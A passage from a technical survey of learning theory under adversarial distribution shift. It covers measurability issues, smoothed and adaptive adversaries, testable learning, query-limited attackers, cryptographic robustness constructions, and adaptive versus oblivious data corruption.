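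Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the set of possible examples is finite or countably infinite, which makes every rule measurable. Digital images and floating-point numbers satisfy this assumption, but the real line in the running example does not. The version of the guarantee with two separate probabilities also needs weaker assumptions, because it bounds the failure probability for each x separately and does not average over the adversary's choices.

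"For every x̃" can cause a similar problem, since on the real line it combines uncountably many events. Research on small perturbations has had to deal with this. Suppose a classifier errs on a set A and the adversary can move each example by up to a distance r. The attack succeeds on every point within r of A, so the risk is the probability of this enlarged set. Standard theory works with Borel sets, which can be built from simple shapes such as balls by countably many unions, intersections and complements. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites a counterexample by Pydi and Jog, which shows that for every r above 0, in two or more dimensions, there is a Borel set A whose enlarged set is not Borel.

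A larger collection of sets, the universal σ-algebra, fixes this. It contains every set that has a well-defined probability under every distribution, once subsets of zero-probability sets are also given probability zero. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that enlarging a set in this collection gives another set in it, so the adversarial risk is well defined. Pydi and Jog similarly settle measurability in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) before proving their main results, including the existence of equilibria between classifier and adversary. These fixes make the probabilities meaningful without changing the size of any bound.

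### Adversaries that choose a new distribution every round

When the adversary chooses Qₓ only once, the test examples are still independent given x, which makes the extension easy. They are no longer independent if the adversary can change the distribution after every example. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies such an adversary. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a classifier, the adversary picks a distribution over labelled examples, and one example is drawn from it. The adversary knows the algorithm and has seen all earlier examples and classifiers, but not the current classifier. The learner cannot abstain. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule in C.

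If the distributions are unrestricted, the learner can fail even on thresholds, because the adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require each distribution to be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of examples can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate on any 1% of the possible examples, but not on a single point.

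An oblivious adversary fixes all its distributions in advance, so the examples are independent and standard VC arguments apply. An adaptive adversary can make each example depend on the earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues restore independence with a coupling. Suppose the adversary chooses the uniform distribution over a set that makes up a fraction σ of the domain. The coupling draws k points uniformly from the whole domain. If any of them land in the adversary's set, it picks one of those at random as the example for this round. If none do, which has probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, it draws the example directly from the set. The example then has the distribution the adversary chose, and the k points are uniform and independent of everything earlier. Other σ-smooth distributions are mixtures of such uniform distributions, so the method covers them too.

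Over T rounds, all the adversary's examples are therefore among kT independent uniform points, except with probability at most T(1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and k = 1,375, this bound is about 1%, and there are 13.75 million independent points. About 14 of them fall in a region with a uniform probability of one in a million, so if the adversary's examples are all among these points, at most about 14 can be in that region. Haghtalab and colleagues use this to bound the regret at about √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), plus a smaller term, and prove a nearly matching lower bound. Ignoring constants, the upper bound is about 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds for d = 2 and σ = 0.01.

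Smoothness also limits the error rate in the one-shot setting. If no set is more than 1/σ times as likely under Q as under P, the error rate of h under Q is at most 1/σ times its error rate under P. When h errs on 0.36% of P and σ = 0.1, no such Q can raise the error rate above 3.6%, even if the adversary knows h and the learner never abstains. Rejectron has to abstain because PQ learning allows Q to put all its probability on one point.

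### Learners that reject the whole test set

PQ learning requires a decision about each example. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a coarser option, TDS learning, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. The learner decides after seeing labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. If it accepts, it returns a classifier that must label every example. With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier it returns must have an error rate of at most ε under Q. If Q equals P, the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ.

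The definition takes the test examples from "some distribution" Q without specifying whether Q may depend on the training sample. Since it gives one probability for the whole experiment, the natural reading is that Q is fixed before the training sample is drawn. The question also changes in this setting because the learner may choose its classifier h after seeing the test examples, in which case the adversary has no h to inspect when choosing Q.

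One of their methods still works when Q depends on the training sample. The learner uses the training data to narrow down the target and find the disagreement region, where rules that are still plausible give different labels. It accepts the test set only if few test examples fall in this region. For thresholds with P uniform between 0 and 1, the region is the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example, and any rule that fits the data is correct everywhere else. The training data alone determine this gap. Once they are fixed, x̃ is an ordinary sample from whatever Q the adversary chose. With 10,000 test examples, the probability that the observed share in the gap is more than 1.6 percentage points below the true share is under 1%. An adversary that knows the gap can fill it with test examples, but the learner then rejects the test set.

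Their other main method compares moments, which are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The learner rejects if the low-order moments of the test set differ from those of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the label. The key lemma applies to any set of test points, however it was chosen. If the moments match, the average squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is nearly the same on the test set as under P, so a polynomial that fits well on P also fits well on the test set. The proof uses random draws from Q only to extend this result to future examples. As with Rejectron, the proof should therefore also work for the test set when Q depends on x, although the 2023 paper does not claim this.

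The adversary can still do a lot of damage by forcing rejections. Suppose the test set has 10,000 examples drawn from P, the standard normal distribution. The average of their squares is close to 1. If the adversary changes one example to 1,000, the average rises to about 101, and the moment test rejects all 10,000 examples. The definition allows this because it requires acceptance only when Q equals P. Rejectron would not start a round of rejections over one example.

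Tolerant TDS learning addresses this weakness by requiring the learner to accept some distributions that differ slightly from P. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recall that any PQ learner yields a tolerant TDS learner. The TDS learner can run the PQ learner and accept if S leaves out only a small share of the test set, labelling the left-out points arbitrarily. By the coupling, S leaves out few test examples whenever Q is close to P. If the PQ learner is Rejectron, the bound on err_Q holds even when the adversary chooses Q after h, and the TDS learner built from it has the same protection.

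In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the conversion in the other direction, which is less direct. When a TDS learner rejects, the conversion uses it as a weak test for telling samples of P from samples of Q. It combines many such tests by boosting, a standard way to build an accurate rule from weak ones. Boosting reruns the weak learner on distributions shaped by earlier runs, so the algorithm itself makes later distributions depend on earlier data. Drawing a fresh sample for each run removes this dependence, as the secret training sample did above.

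The main attraction of TDS learning is speed. For halfspaces with a Gaussian P, the 2023 algorithm needs no ERM oracle, and its running time is the dimension raised to a power of order log(1/ε). For convex sets, however, any TDS learner needs time exponential in the dimension, while ordinary learners need time exponential only in roughly its square root. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this work to the agnostic case, in which no rule in C has to fit the data perfectly. The best possible guarantee in that case is an error rate of order λ + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in C achieves. The adversary's choice of Q affects λ. Suppose the correct labels are positive between 0.2 and 0.4 and on a stretch of length 0.001 near 0.9, and P is uniform between 0 and 1. The best interval errs on only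 0.1% of P. If Q puts all its probability on the short stretch, λ rises to about 0.2, because an interval that covers the short stretch must either miss the long one or include everything between them.

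## Adversaries that can only query the classifier

The adversaries in the last three sections could look inside the classifier h, but many attackers can't. For example, a spammer who uploads images to a platform sees which ones the filter blocks but has no copy of the filter. This access is usually enough for an adversary that only has to find one error and repeat it.

### What a query returns

A query is an input that the adversary submits to see the classifier's output. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) treats the classifier as an oracle that takes x and returns the label h(x). Other oracles can abstain instead of returning a label, or return a numerical score for each label. Scores reveal more than labels because they show whether a small change to x moves it closer to the boundary, while the label changes only when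 x crosses it.

A theorem also has to specify how many queries the adversary may make, whether it can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and what else it knows. An adversary that can only query h may still know the target f, the distribution P or the learner's code.

In the game with a rewritten test set, the adversary queries the classifier before it submits x̃. The learner has not yet chosen S at that point, so the answers are always labels from h and never abstentions.

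### How many queries it takes to find an error

Suppose the adversary draws inputs from P, queries each one, and can tell when the answer is wrong. If h has error rate e under P, each query finds an error with probability e, so the first error takes 1/e queries on average. Goldwasser and colleagues trained two classifiers on handwritten letters, with error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%. The adversary would need about 28 queries on average to find an error in the first and 77 in the second. For a 99% chance of finding one, it would need 126 and 352. A strict limit on queries helps little, since even 20 queries give a 52% chance of finding an error in the first classifier.

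In ordinary learning theory, the error rate is about d/n, so the adversary needs at least about n/d queries on average, up to a logarithmic factor. Ten times as much training data therefore raises this lower bound roughly tenfold.

The adversary must be able to recognise errors, which requires some knowledge of f. A spammer has this knowledge, because a person can see whether an image is explicit. Someone attacking a classifier for lung scans may lack it, but can still query two versions of a scan that differ in a single pixel. If the answers differ and the correct label is the same for both, one of the answers is wrong, and a test set made up equally of the two versions has an error rate of one half.

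Drawing inputs from P is not always the best way to search. In the interval example, h is wrong only between 5 and 6, where P never produces an input, so drawing from P never finds an error. An adversary that knows f can find one immediately by querying 5.5.

An adversary that knows one error can defeat a learner that fixed S in advance. Even for the most damaging attack of this kind on Rejectron, which uses 762 copies of 5.5, the adversary needs to know only one error, n and the tolerance ε.

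### What the code and the training data add

An adversary with unlimited queries can learn h completely if the set of possible inputs is finite. This takes at most 80,000 queries when the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 80,000, but querying every greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would take 2^6,272. Knowing the class can greatly reduce the number of queries. If the adversary knows that h is an interval and has found one number inside it, it can locate both ends by binary search with at most 34 more queries. Finding that first number can still take almost 80,000 queries if it is the only number in the interval.

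A white-box adversary knows the learner's code and training data in addition to h. The code shows how the learner turns x̃ into S, and the training data show which rules in C are still consistent. Rejectron picks its rivals from these rules, so an adversary needs both the code and the training data to predict S.

In the interval example, every query between 0 and 1 returns "negative", so the answers don't reveal where the training examples lie. An adversary that wants to cause false rejections can't find the longest gaps between training examples and has to place its test examples blindly. In the previous section, such a blind attack was only a quarter as effective as one planned with the training data, and unlimited queries to h would not make up the difference.

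An adversary with the code and the training data doesn't need queries if training is deterministic, because it can train h itself, as Głuch and Urbanke (2020) point out in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. If training uses randomness hidden from the adversary, the adversary can still use queries to find out which classifier training produced.

For an adversary with unlimited computing power, the gap between query access and code access comes from how many queries it can make and what it can query. Restricting the adversary to queries would not improve the general √(d/n) rate, because the adversary in the first lower bound needs no access to h.

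### When small perturbations take many queries

The adversary needs many more queries if it may change each honest example only slightly. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) reports that attacks that search directly for a small perturbation take at least 10,000 adaptive queries. The adversary can use fewer queries by training a substitute classifier on the answers and attacking the substitute, since an input that fools one classifier often fools another.

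Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries such an attack needs. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows P, f and the training algorithm, but not the training data or the learner's random choices. After its queries, it must commit to a plan for where to move each possible example. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some adversary, with probability at least 99%, cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack.

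They bound this number from below by counting plans. After q yes-or-no answers, a deterministic adversary can have reached at most 2^q different plans. If each plan succeeds with probability at most p over the classifiers that training might produce, the adversary succeeds with probability at most 2^q·p. It therefore needs at least log₂(0.99/p) queries to succeed with probability 0.99. If p is 2^(−100), it needs at least 100 queries.

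Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. All examples, including the 2m used for training, lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one positive and one negative. If a point falls in a long gap between training examples on its segment, the closest training example may be on the other segment, and the classifier then mislabels the point. The adversary learns almost nothing about distant gaps from a query near one gap. It therefore needs a number of queries proportional to m to cause more than a certain fraction of the damage that a white-box adversary can cause.

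This result gives no protection against an adversary that can repeat an error, since it needs to find only one. For a fixed distance between the segments, the error rate under P doesn't shrink as m grows, because the additional training examples are spread over longer segments. The number of queries needed to find one error therefore stays about the same.

Ashtiani and colleagues show that, for some classes, if an adversary can find every harmful perturbation with few queries, then a learner can train a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. They also study whether users who bought a classifier can check its robustness by querying it. One query is enough to check whether the classifier errs on a labelled example, but for some simple classes, no finite number of queries is enough to certify robustness.

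### A classifier with a secret matrix

Shi and colleagues propose a classifier whose defence depends on a matrix that the adversary doesn't know. For a problem with N classes, the learner draws this matrix of random plus and minus signs, with one row for each class and M columns. Each column splits the classes into two groups, and the learner trains a binary classifier to tell the groups apart. To label a new input, it compares the M binary answers with each row. It returns the class with the closest row if fewer than a fraction r of the signs differ, and abstains otherwise.

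The adversary knows the training data and the training algorithm, but not the matrix. It submits a list of queries fixed in advance and receives a class or an abstention for each. It must then perturb a given, correctly classified image so that the learner returns a different class.

The guarantee rests on an unproved assumption about a single binary classifier that separates the image's class from the adversary's target class. The other classes fall into the two groups at random. Shi and colleagues assume that any permitted perturbation fails to change this classifier's answer with some probability δ that isn't too small. Two rows of the matrix differ in about half the columns, and the perturbation fails in at least a fraction δ of those on average. The perturbed image's answers should therefore differ from the target's row in at least a fraction δ/2 of the columns. By Hoeffding's inequality,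 the chance that they come within the limit r is at most

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With M = 500, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, this is about 1 in 22,000 for each target class.

The proof uses a style borrowed from cryptography, turning any attack on the whole classifier into an attack on one binary classifier, but it does not assume that the adversary has limited computing power. The gap comes from keeping the matrix secret, because an adversary that knew it could retrain all M binary classifiers and attack them directly.

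The bound above applies if queries reveal nothing about individual columns, but the proof of that step is weak. It counts the sign patterns that lie exactly on the border between a class and abstention, as if all patterns were equally likely. For an input that resembles some class, the binary classifiers' answers tend to match that class's row. If each classifier disagrees with the row with probability 5%, the chance of landing exactly on the border is about 8%, but the proof requires it to be exponentially small. An adversary might find such inputs by gradually blending one image into another.

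Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 random binary classifiers and found that it held for most pairs of classes. The main exception was the frog class, because many images were vulnerable to attacks meant to make them look like frogs.

### Signatures that an efficient adversary can't forge

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) limit the adversary's computing power. They construct a problem on which an unlimited adversary can fool the classifier but a polynomial-time adversary can't, unless it breaks a digital signature scheme.

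In such a scheme, a signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer can sign any message with the signing key, and anyone can check the signature with the verification key. The scheme is secure if an efficient algorithm without the signing key has only a negligible probability of signing a new message, even after seeing a valid signature for another message. Garg and colleagues need short signatures, which exist if some functions are easy to compute but exponentially hard to invert.

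The construction starts from any classifier h with error rate α that an adversary can fool by changing a few bits of its input. Nature generates each example of the new problem as follows.

1. Draw an example x with its label from the original problem.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys, sign x with the signing key, and discard that key.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover it even if some of its bits have changed.
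4. Output x, the signature and the encoded key, with the original label.

The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid for x and abstains otherwise. The adversary receives one such example with its label and may change a limited number of bits. It can also query the classifier and draw more examples. The adversary wins if the classifier returns a wrong label, or if the adversary leaves the example unchanged and the classifier does not return the right label.

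Suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits and the code can correct 500 changes. An adversary that may change at most 500 bits can't alter the decoded key. If it leaves x alone, the classifier returns h(x) or abstains, so changing the signature doesn't help. If it changes x, it needs a valid signature for the new x under the old key, which is a forgery. An efficient adversary that won noticeably more often than α would therefore yield an efficient forger. The forger would take a verification key and one signed example, run the adversary on them, and output the altered example with its new signature. Since no such forger exists, the adversary wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount.

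An adversary with unlimited computing power can find an x that fools h and then try every possible signature until one is valid. If changing 10 bits of x fools h and a signature has 256 bits, this attack changes at most 266 bits, below the limit of 500.

The code is necessary because every example comes with its own verification key. Without the code, the adversary could replace that key with a similar one of its own and sign anything. A single key pair for all examples would avoid this problem, but then the learner would need the verification key as well as the training examples, and whoever generated the examples would have to keep the signing key secret.

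Formally, the adversary can only query the classifier. But the classifier contains no secret, and the same proof works if the adversary can read its code, provided that h is efficient to run. The gap is therefore between adversaries with limited and unlimited computing power, and it does not depend on hiding the code.

The construction also doesn't protect a test set that the adversary can rewrite at will. Such an adversary can generate its own keys and sign any x that fools h. It can also attack without modifying any example. It draws honest examples until the classifier errs on one, which takes about 1/α draws, and then fills the test set with copies of that example.

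A second construction works without abstentions. The label is whether the signature is valid, and each example contains many copies of the signature. The classifier outputs "valid" if at least one copy is valid. To make a valid example look invalid, the adversary would have to spoil every copy, which takes more changes than it is allowed. To make an invalid example look valid, it would have to forge a signature. An efficient adversary therefore almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computing power can forge a signature for every invalid example, which is half of all examples.

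*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) uses signatures to construct a task on which a learner with few parameters can resist efficient adversaries, but needs many parameters to resist computationally unlimited ones.

Garg and colleagues also prove that any such gap between unlimited and efficient adversaries depends on some computational assumption. Given a classifier and an example, one can efficiently write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a permitted change would fool the classifier. A program that solved these formulas efficiently would find a successful attack whenever one exists. So if unlimited adversaries succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, there must be an efficient way to generate satisfiable formulas that no efficient program can solve. In particular, the gap disappears if P = NP. The argument requires the learner and the source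 of examples to be efficient too. It is still not known whether computational hardness can protect classifiers for natural problems such as image recognition.

### When the learner's computing power is limited too

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) allows the attacker to submit any inputs but limits the computing power of both sides. The defender has a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and the attacker can inspect everything except a random string that the rule uses. A defence succeeds if, against every attacker below a certain size, either the model answers mostly correctly or the rule flags a noticeably different share of the attacker's inputs than of honest inputs. A transferable attack is a single attacker that gets many wrong answers from every defender below a certain size, without having its inputs flagged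 at a noticeably different rate from honest ones.

One of their examples uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each honest input contains the public key, a bit, and an encryption of that bit. The label is the bit, so a learner can read it directly. The attacker, who does not need to query the model, picks two random bits, leaves one visible and encrypts the other. The correct label is now the encrypted bit, so a defender that reads the visible bit is wrong half the time. A defender that did noticeably better, or could tell these inputs from honest ones, would have broken the encryption.

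Rejectron could defend against this attack if its ERM had unlimited computing power. Suppose C consists of the rule that reads the visible bit and, for each possible secret key, the rule that decrypts with it. C is finite, so its VC dimension is finite and the guarantee applies with enough data. If h reads the visible bit, the rule with the true secret key agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees on about half of the attacker's inputs. Rejectron can therefore use that rule to reject the inputs that h gets wrong, but the ERM would have to break the encryption to find it.

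Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn has either a transferable attack or a defence, if the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's resources. Ignoring constants, a circuit with a trillion gates would face opponents with fewer than a million. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption and treats the contest as a zero-sum game between all small attackers and all small defenders. Either some mixture of attackers does well against every defender, or some mixture of defenders does well against every attacker, and a mixture of a limited number of circuits suffices. If the defenders win, the learner publishes its ordinary model and uses the mixture to flag inputs. Depending on a private coin toss, it either copies the mixture's flag or flags the input if the mixture's label differs from the model's.

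*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) allowed a third outcome, a watermark that lets whoever trained a model prove ownership. The newer result removes this outcome, but its guarantees are still weak. For one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of inputs while changing the flag rate by at most two percentage points. The alternative is a defence that limits errors to 54% or makes the flag rate differ by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

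The proof relies on each input having one correct label, because otherwise a disagreement would not necessarily reveal an error. For tasks with many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case in which both alternatives fail at slightly less than a quadratic gap. The construction requires several strong cryptographic assumptions, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

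In that task, each valid answer is also a new question, further along a long computation that has no substantial shortcuts. The attacker asks the published model a question, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats. If training used S steps, about √S queries take the attacker beyond the point the model can reach, and the model gives an invalid answer. The attacker encrypts its questions with keys it holds, which lets it check the answers while hiding from the model how far along each question is. This attack needs only query access, and no published model of limited running time can withstand it. A defender that waits for the question can withstand it, because it only has to continue from that point in the computation for about √S more steps.

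## Adversaries that see the sample and adversaries that do not

An adversary that rewrites a test set sees the true test examples z before it acts, while one that chooses a test distribution Q must commit to Q before any examples are drawn from it. The coupling described earlier lets the rewriting adversary imitate any choice of Q, so seeing the sample can't hurt it. It is harder to say how much seeing the sample helps, a question statisticians have mostly studied for adversaries that may corrupt only a limited share of the data.

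### Corrupting a sample and corrupting a distribution

A sample-adaptive adversary sees the sample drawn from a distribution P and then changes it. A sample-oblivious adversary changes P before the sample is drawn. To compare the two, we limit them to the same amount of corruption. If the adaptive adversary may replace a fraction η of the examples with any others, the oblivious adversary may replace P with any distribution within total variation distance η of P.

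The difference can be large. Suppose P is uniform over an unknown set of numbers, and a statistician estimates the size of the set by counting repeats among 10,000 draws. If the set has a million members, about 50 pairs of draws match, and if it has half a million, about 100 do.

Suppose an adversary can delete 2% of the data. An oblivious adversary has to delete 2% of the distribution, for example by ruling out 20,000 of the million numbers. Whichever part it removes, the expected number of matching pairs among 10,000 draws stays between 50 and about 51, so the estimate hardly changes. An adaptive adversary looks at the draws and deletes one member of each matching pair. This takes about 50 of its 200 deletions, or 100 if the set has half a million members. The statistician then sees no repeats from either set and can't tell the two apart.

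In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove a general version of this gap. If the set can have up to M members, estimating its size takes about √M examples against oblivious deletion and about M against adaptive deletion, up to logarithmic factors.

### A larger sample and a random subsample

The statistician can recover by collecting more data than the method needs. Suppose nature draws 100 million examples from the set of a million numbers, and the adversary deletes two million of them. The statistician then picks 10,000 of the remaining examples at random and counts the repeats among them. Each number appears about 100 times in the full sample, so two million deletions are too few to remove the repeats. Whatever the adversary deletes, the expected number of matching pairs in the subsample is between 49 and 53.

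Blanc and Valiant show that this remedy works for any algorithm and every type of corruption in their framework. Each type assigns a weight to changing one example x into another example y. Leaving x unchanged has weight 0, and an infinite weight forbids the change. The adaptive adversary may make any changes whose average weight over the sample is at most 1. The oblivious adversary may choose any Q for which some coupling of P and Q has an expected weight of at most 1. If every change has weight 1/η, these are the two adversaries defined above. Other weights describe adversaries that can only delete examples, only add them, or only change their labels.

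The theorem also depends on the degree g, the largest number of values that any one example can end up with under the adversary's allowed changes. For deletion, g is 2 because the adversary either keeps or removes each example. It is also 2 for changes to a positive or negative label. For arbitrary replacement, g is the number of possible examples.

Let A be any algorithm that takes n examples. Let A′ take m examples, draw n of them uniformly at random without replacement, and run A on those. Theorem 3 of Blanc and Valiant concerns any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether an estimate is off by more than 10%. If

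m = O(n⁴ (ln g)² / ε⁴),

then for every P, the highest probability with which the adaptive adversary can make A′ pass the test is within ε of the highest probability with which the oblivious adversary can make A pass it. A′ is also efficient if A is, apart from having to collect the larger sample.

The statistician must draw the random subsample after the corruption. In the example, an adversary that knew which 10,000 draws the statistician would use could delete the 50 or so repeats among them, and the other draws would not help. The method therefore requires the choice of subsample to be hidden from the adversary, but the data can be public. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a data set private gives little more robustness than publishing it.

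### Why subsampling removes the advantage

One half of the theorem is that the adaptive adversary can do at least as much damage as the oblivious one. This follows from the coupling, with a small correction because the adaptive adversary must stay within its budget on every sample, not just on average.

The other half would follow if, for each adaptive adversary, a single distribution Q produced the same subsamples, but such a Q doesn't always exist. Suppose P is a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1, and the adversary may change half the sample. It can look at the sample and flip every example with the rarer outcome, so that all the examples agree. A subsample of two is then (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. Independent draws from a single Q can't do this, because if Q gives both outcomes, the two draws sometimes differ.

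However, an oblivious adversary can produce the same result by tossing its own coin to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". The coin toss does not help the adversary, since one of the two distributions does at least as much damage as the average over both. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive corruption is within ε of a mixture of oblivious ones.

The mixture comes from the "pinning lemma", which statistical physicists and computer scientists discovered independently. For a suitable k, once k randomly chosen examples of the corrupted sample are revealed, the n examples that the algorithm uses are nearly independent of each other. In the coin case, revealing one example determines all the rest. Each possible result of the reveal gives one component of the mixture.

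Revealing too few examples leaves some dependence, which the proof bounds by about n√(ln g/k). Revealing too many creates a second error, of about n√(k ln g/m), because an oblivious adversary with a limited budget might not be able to turn P into anything like the resulting components. If we revealed the entire sample, for example, each component would be a distribution over just those m points. Keeping the dependence below ε requires k to be about n² ln g/ε², and keeping the second error below ε then requires m to be about n⁴(ln g)²/ε⁴, which is the sample size in the theorem.

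### The price of the theorem

For the repeat-counting method with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of about 5 × 10¹⁹, ignoring the constant factor, although 100 million examples were enough. The formula's number is so large because the theorem has to cover the worst algorithm and the worst adversary of each type.

For some tasks, such as estimating the size of a set, m must grow like n², up to logarithmic factors. Blanc and Valiant also prove that, for some algorithms, subsampling works only if m is at least about n ln g. They report a later result showing that the equivalence can fail completely when the number of possible examples is infinite. A certain class of distributions can be learned from finitely many examples when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does.

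The question goes back to 2022, when Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan conjectured that the two kinds of adversary are equivalent. They proved it for adversaries that only add examples, and for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages. In 2023, Canonne, Hopkins, Li, Liu and Narayanan showed that the equivalence can't be exact. They studied testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution while an adversary adds examples. When n examples are enough against the oblivious adversary, the adaptive one can force the tester to use about n^(4/3).

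### What this means for rewritten test sets

The theorem covers an adversary that may rewrite an entire test set if we set η = 1, so that every change is allowed and the oblivious counterpart may choose any Q. Fix the training data, which also fixes h. Suppose a learner has a guarantee that holds for every Q, even one chosen after h. The learner can then collect m test examples, use a random n of them to choose S, and apply S to the rest. By the theorem, its average error rate on the rest is at most ε above the highest average error rate that any Q could cause. The probability that S rejects too much of P also rises by at most ε.

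Rejectron does not need this conversion, because its own proof already covers rewritten test sets. With n = 10,000, 80,000 possible examples and ε = 0.01, the conversion would require more than 10²⁶ test examples. It is more relevant to learners whose only known guarantee is for test examples drawn from a distribution, such as the fast algorithms for halfspaces by Goel, Shetty and colleagues. Even for these learners, it removes only the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the test sample. If the original guarantee requires Q to be fixed before the training data are drawn, the converted guarantee still fails against an adversary that has seen those data.

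The theorem also does not bound rej(z), the share of true test examples that the learner rejects. Its test depends only on the algorithm's output, and the algorithm never receives z. The earlier attack that hid an unseen positive among copies of honest examples did harm by raising rej(z), and it required the adversary to see z.

### When the adversary watches the sampling

Blanc and Valiant's results extend to some adversaries that act while the data arrive. In the "malicious noise" model, for example, the adversary corrupts each example knowing the earlier ones but not the later ones. Subsampling still works because the algorithm picks its subsample only after the whole sample has arrived.

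A program that monitors network traffic doesn't have the memory to store everything, so it has to decide at once whether to keep each element of the stream, and its later behaviour may reveal what it kept. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this as a game in which an adversary tries to make the sample misrepresent the stream. In each round the adversary submits an element, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the resulting sample before submitting the next element.

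If elements can be any numbers between 0 and 1, a simple attack ensures that the sample always consists of the smallest elements so far. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the adversary continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half, always submitting the midpoint of what remains. Suppose the sampler keeps 0.5, discards 0.75 and 0.625, and keeps 0.5625. Both numbers in the sample are now smaller than both discarded ones. The next midpoint will fall between the two groups, so this stays true whether or not the sampler keeps it. If the sampler keeps each of 10,000 elements with probability 1%, its sample will be roughly the 100 smallest, and the sample's median will rank around 50th in the stream instead of 5,000th.

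This is the same uniform sampling that defeated the adaptive adversary above, and it still uses fresh coin tosses in every round. This adversary succeeds because it sees the outcome of each toss before choosing the next element.

The attack needs ever finer numbers, since each round adds a binary digit. It is much weaker if there are few possible elements. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call a sample an ε-approximation for a collection R of sets if, for every set in R, the share of the sample that lies in the set is within ε of the share of the stream that does. They prove that a reservoir sampler, which keeps a uniform sample of fixed size k by overwriting old elements at random, achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ against any such adversary if

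k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε².

For the sets "all numbers above a cut-off" among the whole numbers from 1 to 80,000, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a sample of about 3,320 elements is enough, however long the stream is. If the stream were fixed in advance, the VC dimension of R, which is 1 here, could replace ln|R|. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use an improved version of the attack to show that it can't do so against the adaptive adversary, because for some collections of VC dimension 1 the sampler fails if k is below a constant times ln|R|/ln n, where n is the length of the stream.

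### Littlestone dimension

The bound with ln|R| is useless for infinite collections, even very simple ones. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) identifies the Littlestone dimension as the quantity that should replace ln|R|.

The Littlestone dimension L of a class of rules is defined using a game tree. Each internal node holds a point and has two branches, one for the label "negative" and one for "positive". All paths from the root to the leaves have the same length. A class shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in the class gives each point on the path the label of the branch taken. L is the length of the paths in the deepest tree that the class shatters. It is at least the VC dimension d, because a class that shatters d points also shatters the tree in which every path goes through those d points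 in the same order.

For example, a threshold on the whole numbers from 1 to 7 labels every number to the right of some cut-off positive, which gives eight different rules. The tree has 4 at its root. If 4 is positive, the cut-off lies to its left, so the next point is 2. If 4 is negative, the next point is 6. The third level contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the eight paths leads to exactly one rule, so the class shatters this tree. The class cannot shatter a deeper tree, because that tree would have at least 16 paths and each would require a different rule. L is therefore 3, while d is 1, because no threshold can label one point positive and a point to its right negative.

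On the whole numbers from 1 to 80,000, the same argument gives L = 16. On the real line, there is always another midpoint to ask about, so L is infinite. An adversary that presents points one at a time can walk down the tree, always choosing the branch that contradicts the learner. It can force a learner that must always answer to make on the order of L mistakes, and the best learner makes no more than that.

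The sampling attack also walks down such a tree, choosing the branch according to whether the sampler kept the last element. Alon and colleagues prove that if L is finite, a uniform sample of size O((L + log(1/δ))/ε²) is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ, against any adaptive adversary and for a stream of any length. They also prove that no sampler has such a guarantee when L is infinite.

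Their proof has to replace Sauer's lemma, which counts the ways a class can label a fixed set of points, because here the points depend on the sampler's coins. An adaptive version of the lemma, which Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2009, counts procedures that go through a stream and label each point using only the points so far. For streams of length n, about n^L procedures are enough to reproduce every rule in the class on every possible stream. We can list these procedures before the game begins, so a union bound over them is valid whatever the adversary does. Alon and colleagues apply this idea to a stream of only twice the sample size, and use a finer argument to remove a remaining logarithmic factor.

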